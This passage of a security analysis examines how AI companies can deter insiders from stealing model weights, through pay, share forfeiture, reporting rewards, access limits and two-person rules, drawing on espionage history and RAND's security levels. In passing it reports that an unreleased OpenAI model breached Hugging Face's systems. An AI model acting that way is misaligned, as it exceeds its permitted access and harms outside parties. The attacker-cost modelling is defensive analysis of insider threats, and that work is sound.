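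Pay is therefore an expensive deterrent when detection is unlikely. If the chance of detection is 5 percent, a company would have to put another $20 million at stake for each employee with access to the weights to add $1 million to the minimum, or $4 billion for 200 such employees. The total would fall to $400 million, or $2 million each, if the chance of detection were 50 percent.

Some of the extra pay would also help the company keep its staff. Becker and Stigler suggested that an employer could recover the cost of high salaries by charging an entrance fee for the job. An AI company could get a similar effect by paying less at the start and more in shares that vest late.

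### What happened when officials earned more

Nobody seems to have tested whether higher pay deters espionage or the theft of company secrets. The nearest evidence comes from bribery.

In *Bureaucratic corruption and the rate of temptation*, Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001) compared low-income countries and found less corruption where civil servants earned more relative to manufacturing workers. Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2002) estimated that ending corruption through pay alone would require civil-service salaries of three to seven times the manufacturing wage. They had also warned, in *Corruption and the Rate of Temptation* (1997), that corruption could be causing the low pay. Corrupt governments are often short of money, and some may pay less because they assume that their officials already live on bribes.

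A corruption crackdown in Buenos Aires gives better evidence, because the intensity of auditing changed during it. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracks what the city's public hospitals paid for basic supplies in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by 15 percent in the first nine months, then rose but stayed 10 percent below their old level. When auditing was most intense, managers' pay made no difference to prices, presumably because few managers dared to cheat. Once auditing eased to an intermediate level, hospitals whose managers earned 10 percent more paid at least 2 percent less for supplies.

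Higher pay had no visible effect on corruption when there was no risk of punishment. U4's *Pay for honesty?* (2008), a briefing from an anti-corruption research center, reports that purchasing managers at 33 Buenos Aires hospitals earned about $375 a month more than they could have elsewhere. By the formula above, a year of that premium would deter bribes of up to $500 if the chance of getting caught were 10 percent. But the city never fired, disciplined or investigated a purchasing manager while it was collecting the price data, and the size of the premium was unrelated to the signs of corruption. In Venezuela, hospitals that paid purchasing managers more also paid more for supplies, possibly because some directors and managers were colluding.

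Ghana doubled police salaries in July 2010, partly to stop officers from taking bribes at roadblocks, but officers then took more bribe money overall. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* used records of more than 2,100 truck trips between the Ghanaian port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. It compared the change in police bribes with the change in bribes to officials whose pay had not doubled, including Ghanaian customs officers and police in Burkina Faso. The pay rise increased the effort Ghanaian police put into getting bribes by 19 percent and the amount they took per stop by 25 to 28 percent, although they collected bribes less often.

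If officers ran no risk of losing their jobs, higher pay should not have affected bribes. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang think the raise changed the income officers compared their own with, which made them want more.

The best data on the role of enforcement come from Hong Kong, where Bris and colleagues studied 90 government departments over the period 1974 to 2019. When a department's average pay rose by 10 percent, convictions for corruption fell by 10 to 18 percent and the total value of bribes by 4 to 5 percent within three years. This relationship disappeared around Hong Kong's return to China in 1997, when the public was unsure whether enforcement would continue, and returned once people realized that it had. Deterrence apparently depends on the risk people believe they are running, so an AI company's monitoring may do little to help higher pay deter theft if employees do not know about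 it.

### How far bribery resembles espionage

A corrupt official and an insider at an AI company both sell the use of a position and risk losing it. But an official typically takes many small bribes, and a government benefits if higher pay reduces the average level of bribery. An attacker after model weights needs only one employee to agree. Suppose a 10 percent raise reduced the share of employees who would agree by 18 percent, the largest effect on convictions in Hong Kong. In the worked example of a state recruiting an engineer, that share would fall from 5 to 4.1 percent, and the state would need about 24 approaches instead of 20, which would cost roughly $400,000 more.

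A single payment for weights could also equal many years of salary, whereas the average bribe on Ghana's roads was just under a dollar. Spies risk long prison sentences, so their job is a smaller part of what they stand to lose.

Many American spies had debts, which seems to support higher pay, and a raise might have delayed Ames's spying. But people who spend more as they earn more can get into debt at any salary. Hanssen got deep into debt despite his FBI salary and years of payments from the KGB.

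Some offenders, such as Tolkachev and Williams, were already well paid, so high pay is not enough to deter everyone. It may still have some effect, because nobody knows how many other well-paid employees it deterred. Pay does even less to deter someone who spies for a cause, as Ana Montes did.

Pay may also affect B, the personal cost of betraying an employer. Van Rijckeghem and Weder discuss a theory in which officials take bribes only until their income seems fair to them. If insiders behave the same way, fair pay would make them less willing to steal even if they expected to get away with it. That might have mattered for Karabasevic, who was unhappy at AMSC. But Ghana's doubling of police salaries suggests that higher pay doesn't reliably produce gratitude.

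### What AI employees stand to lose

*Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compensation costs averaged $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $1.28 million a year, or two-thirds more than Williams earned in his best full year. The average covers all staff, so some researchers presumably get much more.

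Many employees have also become rich by selling shares. The Chinese technology news site 36氪 reported in *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026) that about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock in October 2025. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the others averaged about $8.3 million. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put sales by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion by June 2026. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) that OpenAI bought about $7 billion more from current and former employees in August.

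Shares already sold no longer count toward L, so L depends on how much employees have yet to earn. If $1 million of the average yearly cost per employee at Anthropic were in shares, a new employee who received four years' worth at once would have $4 million to lose. At a 5 percent chance of getting caught, that potential loss would add $200,000 to the minimum, which is less than the Russian broker paid Williams for his first hacking tool.

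Even unvested shares may deter an employee less than their face value suggests, because people sometimes give them up voluntarily. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. If most of that package was still unvested, the threat of losing it did not make the researcher stay. An employee who already plans to leave has little reason to fear losing shares that would vest after the planned departure.

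Large rewards can also make those who miss out resentful. In its October 2025 share sale, OpenAI let employees sell only shares they had held for at least two years, so recent recruits could not take part. 36氪 expects them to feel let down when they compare themselves with longer-serving colleagues. There is no evidence that this has led anyone to steal, but a company could pay very well on average and still have employees who feel unfairly treated.

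### After employees can sell their shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Its shares had an offering price of $83, opened at $111.50 and closed at $88.30 that Friday, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Insiders still held billions of shares they could not yet sell. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the company's filing lists the earliest dates when more of the restricted stock can be sold.

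A dismissed employee normally keeps vested shares, even ones that cannot be sold yet, so these add little to L unless a contract or a court can take them away. Unvested shares do add to L, but their value changes with the share price. A grant worth $5 million at Anthropic's opening price was worth less than $4 million at that Friday's close. The unvested amount also shrinks over time. If $5 million vests evenly over four years and the company grants nothing more, only $1.25 million is still unvested after three years, which adds $62,500 to the minimum at a 5 percent chance of detection.

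Wealth can make an employee harder to bribe even after the shares are sold. Suppose going to prison would feel as bad as losing half of one's wealth. A 5 percent chance of prison would then be like losing 2.5 percent of that wealth, or $25,000 for someone with $1 million and $250,000 for someone with $10 million. A listing that lets employees sell their shares may therefore remove one deterrent but strengthen another. No case shows which effect is larger, and neither deterrent would stop a wealthy employee who acts for a cause.

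Deferred pay has another drawback for security. It gives employees a reason to stay, as Alfozan's unvested stock allegedly did, so it may keep disloyal employees at the company.

### People with access but no shares

Paying engineers more does not raise the attacker's cost if the attacker can recruit someone else. Contractors, cloud providers' staff and suppliers' workers may have access to a company's systems without owning any of its shares. Herbig found that contractors made up a growing share of American espionage offenders after 1990. People in such jobs sometimes accept small bribes, as Coinbase support agents and the Brazilian IT worker Roque did.

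Suppose an outside worker would lose $500,000 if caught, including the value of time in prison, and sees a 10 percent chance of being caught. If the betrayal feels as bad as losing $50,000, the minimum payment the worker would accept is $100,000. The engineer's minimum in the worked example was $3 million. If both can deliver the weights, the attacker needs to pay only $100,000, and doubling the engineer's pay would not change that.

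Raising the outside worker's pay would help only slightly. An extra $60,000 a year for three years would put $180,000 more at stake and raise the minimum by $18,000. The AI company may not control that person's pay, although it can set conditions in its contract with the supplier.

### Cheaper ways to raise the minimum

A company can increase what a thief would lose without raising pay. A *forfeiture clause* could let it cancel an employee's vested shares if a court finds that the employee stole its secrets. The clause would work best before employees sold their shares, so the company could also require people with access to the weights to keep some of their stock until a year or two after their access ends. Like Becker and Stigler's entrance fee, that stock would serve as a guarantee of good conduct.

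Like high pay, such a clause matters only if the thief gets caught. Employment law may also limit a company's ability to take back earned pay. Employees would resent a clause that their managers could use against critics or people who join a competitor, so the clause should apply only to proven theft.

Helping employees with debt can relieve the pressure that makes a bribe attractive. If one in ten of the 200 employees with access needed a $50,000 loan, the company would have to lend $1 million, most of which it would presumably get back. Employees of AI companies can be short of cash despite owning valuable stock. 金融界 notes that options and restricted shares can cause tax and cash-flow problems when a company stays private for a long time. Loans would not have satisfied Ames for long. Employees may also hide their debts if they think they will lose their access by asking for help, so the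 program would have to be confidential.

A reward for reporting an approach looks like the best value. An employee who accepts a bribe gives up the reward, so the condition for accepting becomes:

P > c × L + B + R

The reward, R, is not multiplied by the chance of getting caught, as the loss of shares is, because an employee who reports a genuine approach can be fairly sure of receiving it. A $1 million reward would therefore add $1 million to everyone's minimum, and the company would pay it only when someone reported an approach. The next table applies these measures to the worked example, in which the engineer has $20 million to lose and a 10 percent chance of getting caught.

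| Measure | Engineer's minimum | Attacker's total cost | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $6.5 million | None |
| Another $20 million in unvested shares for each of 200 employees | $5 million | $8.5 million | $4 billion |
| Forfeiture clause covering $10 million in vested shares | $4 million | $7.5 million | Little cash, but possible resentment |
| $1 million reward for reporting an approach | $4 million | $7.5 million | $1 million per confirmed report |

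The reward would raise the outside worker's minimum by a much larger proportion, from $100,000 to $1.1 million. The reward can also cover people whose pay the company does not set.

More reports would make each approach riskier for the attacker. If the reward raised the chance of exposure in the worked example from 1 to 5 percent per approach, 20 approaches would cost $6 million instead of $2 million, and the total would reach $11.5 million, more than the $10 million budget of an ordinary state operation. If half of the employees who refused reported the approach, instead of a tenth, the attacker's chance of recruiting someone before the first report would also fall, from 34 percent to under 10 percent.

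These figures depend on employees recognizing an approach. An attacker who poses as a journalist or an ordinary recruiter may give them nothing obvious to report. A large reward could also tempt people to invent approaches or stage them with friends, so the company would need investigators to check each claim before paying. A reward also does little to stop volunteers, because nobody has approached them.

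## Does restricting and dividing access raise that cost?

Vetting and pay are meant to make employees less willing to steal. A company can also limit what a willing employee can deliver. It can give fewer people access to the weights, or use *compartmentalization*, which divides information and access so that each person reaches only what the job needs. It can also adopt a *two-person rule*, which requires at least two authorized people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. The US military has long applied such a rule to nuclear weapons.

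### How many willing people an attacker needs

Suppose one employee in 1,000 would be willing to steal the weights, and that each person's willingness is independent of everyone else's. If *p* is that probability and *n* people have access, the chance that at least one of them is willing is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With 300 people the chance is 26 percent, and with 30 it is 3 percent. If the theft takes two people, the chance that at least two are willing is:

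1 − (1 − p)^n − n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1)

The last term subtracts the cases in which exactly one person is willing, because that person can do nothing alone. The chance falls to about 3.7 percent with 300 people and 0.04 percent with 30.

Compartmentalization can have a similar effect. If 300 people each know a whole secret, the chance that at least one of them would sell it is 26 percent. If the secret has three parts and a separate group of 100 people knows each part, the chance that all three groups include someone willing to sell is only 0.09 percent. Dividing the secret helps in this way only if the parts are useless on their own.

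These results depend heavily on the assumed share of willing people. The next table adds two other values for that share, Taylor and Snow's maximum rate of treason (1 in 100,000) and the 1 in 20 from the worked example of a state recruiting an engineer.

| Share willing | 300 people, one needed | 30 people, one needed | 300 people, two needed | 30 people, two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.0004% | Under 0.00001% |
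| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3% | 3.7% | 0.04% |
| 1 in 20 | Over 99.9% | 79% | Over 99.9% | 45% |

If an attacker can persuade one employee in 20, limiting access to 30 people still leaves a 79 percent chance that at least one of them would agree. Limiting access therefore protects better against volunteers, who are rare, than against a skilled recruiter.

Access limits can still make recruitment more expensive. In the worked example, recruiting one insider cost the attacker $6.5 million. If the theft took two, the attacker would need an average of 40 approaches instead of 20, and twice the payment and support. In millions of dollars, the total would be:

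0.5 + 40 × 0.1 + 2 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 12.5

That exceeds the $10 million budget of an ordinary state operation. Each insider would also have to worry that the other might confess. If that raised the perceived chance of getting caught from 10 to 15 percent, each would want another $1 million, for a total of $14.5 million. The chance of recruiting both before anyone reported an approach would be about 12 percent, compared with 34 percent for recruiting just one. And if only 30 people had access, the attacker might run out of people to approach.

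A short list of suspects also makes each insider easier to identify. If limiting access to 30 people raised the engineer's estimated chance of getting caught from 10 to 20 percent, the minimum payment would rise from $3 million to $5 million, and the total to $8.5 million.

Restricting access may raise the attacker's cost most when it removes people who would sell cheaply. An attacker who pays the outside worker $100,000 spends $3.6 million in total. If that worker cannot reach the weights, the attacker has to use the engineer instead and spend $6.5 million.

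### When one insider recruits another

The arithmetic assumes that one person's willingness is independent of a colleague's, which was far from true in John Walker's spy ring. After Walker retired from the Navy in 1976, his friend Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman, kept supplying him with secrets. Walker later recruited his brother Arthur, who worked for a defense contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor.

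Recruitment by friends and relatives has become more common. In Herbig's data, they brought in 21 percent of the recruits who began spying before 1980 and 41 percent of those who began in 1990 or later.

Suppose each willing person has one close friend among the others with access, and a 10 percent chance of persuading that friend to help. With 30 people and one in 1,000 willing, the chance of finding two accomplices rises from 0.04 percent to about 0.3 percent. The two-person rule still helps, but less than the simple calculation suggests. A company can limit the problem by choosing the second approver from another team, so that an employee cannot rely on a friend.

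Recruiting friends and family carries its own risks. Walker also tried to recruit his daughter Laura, who refused, and his former wife eventually reported him to the FBI.

### The atomic spies

General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". More than 100,000 people worked on the project, and most did not know what they were making. Even so, several people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave secrets to the Soviet Union.

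The most important spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team and a committed communist. He turned down $1,500 from his courier in 1945, though he later accepted £100. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, volunteered in 1944 and is not known to have taken any money. David Greenglass, an Army machinist whose brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg had recruited him, received $500 in 1945, about $9,000 in 2026 dollars.

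Dividing the work did not raise the price of these men's cooperation, because they wanted to help the Soviet Union, so their B in the earlier formula was probably negative. Dividing the work could only limit what they were able to pass on.

Dividing access did not limit the scientists at Los Alamos much. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that they be free to discuss one another's work, because no group could solve its part of the design alone. Klaus Fuchs therefore learned far more about the plutonium bomb than his own calculations required. The Soviet Union could also compare his information with Theodore Hall's, although neither man knew the other was spying.

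Compartmentalization worked better on Greenglass. He knew about parts his workshop made, and physicists who later examined his sketches found them crude. Fuchs knew much less about the plants that produced the plutonium than about the bomb. The Soviet Union had to build its own plants and find its own uranium, and it did not test a bomb until August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved it one or two years.

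Some jobs require access to many separately restricted areas. George Koval, a Soviet agent in the US Army, monitored radiation at Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee. His work took him to many parts of the site that other employees could not enter. A company that lists the researchers with access to its weights could easily overlook someone in a job like his.

### Edward Snowden and the administrators

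Edward Snowden had that kind of job at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. He worked there as a contractor and had been a system administrator, maintaining computers that held other people's secrets. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of classified documents, and he is not known to have been paid for them. A House committee later said he had removed about 1.5 million documents.

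An intelligence agency can stop analysts from reading each other's files, but somebody has to move the files, back them up and repair the system. If the people who do this work have unrestricted access, limiting everyone else's access does little to protect the files from them.

Snowden may also have benefited from a colleague's trust. In 2014 the NSA told Congress that a civilian employee had let him use a password, which gave him access to more material. The employee did not know that he planned to leak it. Snowden has denied tricking his colleagues. If the NSA's account is right, it shows that a thief could get past a two-person rule without an accomplice if the second person is busy or trusting.

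The NSA responded by announcing a two-person rule for its administrators. It also said it would automate much of their work and cut their number, then about 1,000, by roughly 90 percent. But in 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had only partly introduced two-person controls and had not effectively reduced the number of users with special privileges.

AI companies have administrators too, and increasingly use AI agents for similar work. Delaney and colleagues note that companies' internal models, and the employees who use them, often have access to code, training systems and weights. An employee without direct access might therefore be able to instruct an agent that has it. A company that lets only 20 people copy the weights but gives broad permissions to agents used by 2,000 may have restricted access much less than it thinks.

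### Why weights are easier to guard than most secrets

Nobody can memorize terabytes of weights the way Fuchs could memorize the design of a bomb. That rules out a method that has become more common, which is for spies to carry secrets in their own memory. According to Herbig, memory made up 5 percent of the media mentioned in public sources for cases that began before 1980 and 14 percent for cases that began in 1990 or later. The trend is only approximate because those sources often leave out how a spy passed information.

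Electronic files grew even faster, from 3 to 28 percent, while original documents and photographs fell from 51 to 30 percent. This is less reassuring, because weights are electronic files. Size alone does not protect a file if nobody checks what leaves the building. In 2016 the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about 20 years. Agents seized an estimated 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified.

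The main advantage in protecting weights is that few people need to read them. A physicist could not work on the bomb without understanding part of the design, but most AI researchers can run a model, and even train it further, without being able to read the weights file. RAND therefore recommends software that lets people use the weights but not copy them.

Know-how is harder to restrict, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still recommend compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting it, so that fewer people know the whole method.

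### RAND's limits on access and output

In 2024 RAND proposed limits on the number of people who can reach the weights and the amount of data that can leave the systems holding them. The table lists the main limits for RAND's three highest security levels. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Limits on people | Limits on data leaving |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 100 people can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 can make copies | For people running their own code, for example less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year |
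| SL4 | Neither one person nor a pair can physically reach the protected systems without further approval | Hardware limits on all connections combined, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year |
| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone | No more than 50 gigabytes a month from a completely isolated network, and several people must approve each removal |

At SL3, changes to sensitive code need approval from at least two people, and no outside service has access to the weights. Making a full copy requires several approvals, including a senior executive's. SL4 adds a delay before changes take effect, so that more people have time to notice a malicious one.

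A limit on each person's output becomes weaker when several people cooperate. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive one gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to copy a terabyte, but 50 people using their full allowance would need only 20 months. A limit on total output would hold however many people cooperated. RAND also advises a large safety margin, because a compressed or incomplete copy might still be useful to a thief.

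For SL5, RAND describes hardware that could be used instead of the isolated network and that can run or further train a model but cannot release its weights. If it worked as intended, no employee could sell the weights, however much an attacker offered. In 2024, RAND knew of no such hardware and judged that SL5 as a whole was not yet achievable.

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said a company could not secure the weights without drastically cutting that number, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. They disagreed just as strongly about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

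The experts may have had different attackers in mind. If one person in 1,000 is willing to help an attacker, cutting access from 100 people to 20 lowers the chance that at least one of them is willing from about 10 percent to about 2 percent. If one in 20 is willing, the same cut lowers the chance only from over 99 percent to 64 percent.

The number of people with access also depends on what counts as access. A hundred people who can use the weights only through restricted software may pose less danger than five who can copy the file. A company should therefore first reduce the number who can copy the file, which would also disrupt less research.

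### What AI companies have committed to

Anthropic has published the most detail. Anthropic (2026), a history of the company's safety policy, includes plans from October 2024 that resemble parts of SL3. The company planned to end permanent high-level access to the weights and to grant temporary access only with a stated reason and another employee's approval. Researchers would get tools that did not expose the weights directly. Anthropic described these plans as nonbinding.

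Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, about a week before first applying it to a model. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded "sophisticated" insiders and insiders compromised by a state from the threats the standard had to stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading here because the policy defines it by access, not skill. It covers any insider who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. That would include the engineer in the worked example and almost anyone else who could deliver the file. Readers of the policy have disagreed about whether it also covers staff at the cloud companies whose data centers run Anthropic's models.

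Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its much stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, a developer should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use that AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls should cover everyone up to the chief executive, and protection against theft should roughly match RAND's SL4.

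Anthropic says it cannot commit to those recommendations on its own. Its plans for that stage include researching much stronger security and keeping comprehensive logs of important development work. AI would search the logs for signs of trouble from employees or other AI systems. The logs could make an insider more likely to be caught, but they would not necessarily prevent the theft.

OpenAI makes a broader statement about insiders in its *Preparedness Framework*, which Delaney and colleagues quote as saying that safeguards must withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". The framework requires safeguards before release for models at the "High" capability level, and also during development for those at the "Critical" level. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, AI Lab Watch asked the company to specify which attackers it planned to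 withstand and which it did not. It also suggested a principle that even staff should find it very hard to download the weights.

In practice, OpenAI has divided access more strictly than that general wording requires. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had limited which employees could learn about sensitive projects and had moved some technology onto offline computers. The formal commitments may also change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after one of its unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems.

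Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders acting on their own, so the recommendation covers such insiders indirectly. But Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, presents its strictest measures as something the whole industry would need to adopt. The passage on internal risks that Delaney and colleagues cite from Google DeepMind's framework is about models that undermine human control, not disloyal employees.

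All three companies have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to protect against insider threats. The code does not give outsiders a way to compare how many people can reach each company's weights. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies confidentially tell regulators how many people have each level of access. Regulators could then compare those numbers with RAND's limits of 100, 50 and 20.

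### What restrictions cost researchers

Tighter access slows work that depends on the weights. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings requires full access to the weights, and SL3 would prohibit such access outside an isolated network. Researchers would have to rebuild their tools or do that work on the isolated network. Among RAND's experts, the most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

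Suppose a company cut access from 300 people to 30 and the other 270 became 5 percent less productive. At Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million per employee, the lost productivity would cost roughly $17 million a year. In the worked example, the cut raised the attacker's total cost to $8.5 million. Putting another $20 million in shares at stake for each of 200 employees had the same effect, but cost $4 billion. Restricting access looks like much better value, even if the productivity loss is several times higher than assumed. The comparison leaves out the cost of falling behind a competitor, which could be far larger.

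Protecting know-how would disrupt more of the working day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their highest levels of protection to require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Those limits would also curb the discussions that help researchers improve their techniques.

Excessive secrecy can also make work more dangerous. During the Manhattan Project, workers at Oak Ridge handled enriched uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Los Alamos eventually sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger. AI companies face a similar problem if they shut out safety researchers, because some of the work of finding dangerous behavior in a model requires looking inside it. A monitored, isolated network would let them examine the weights without being able to remove them.
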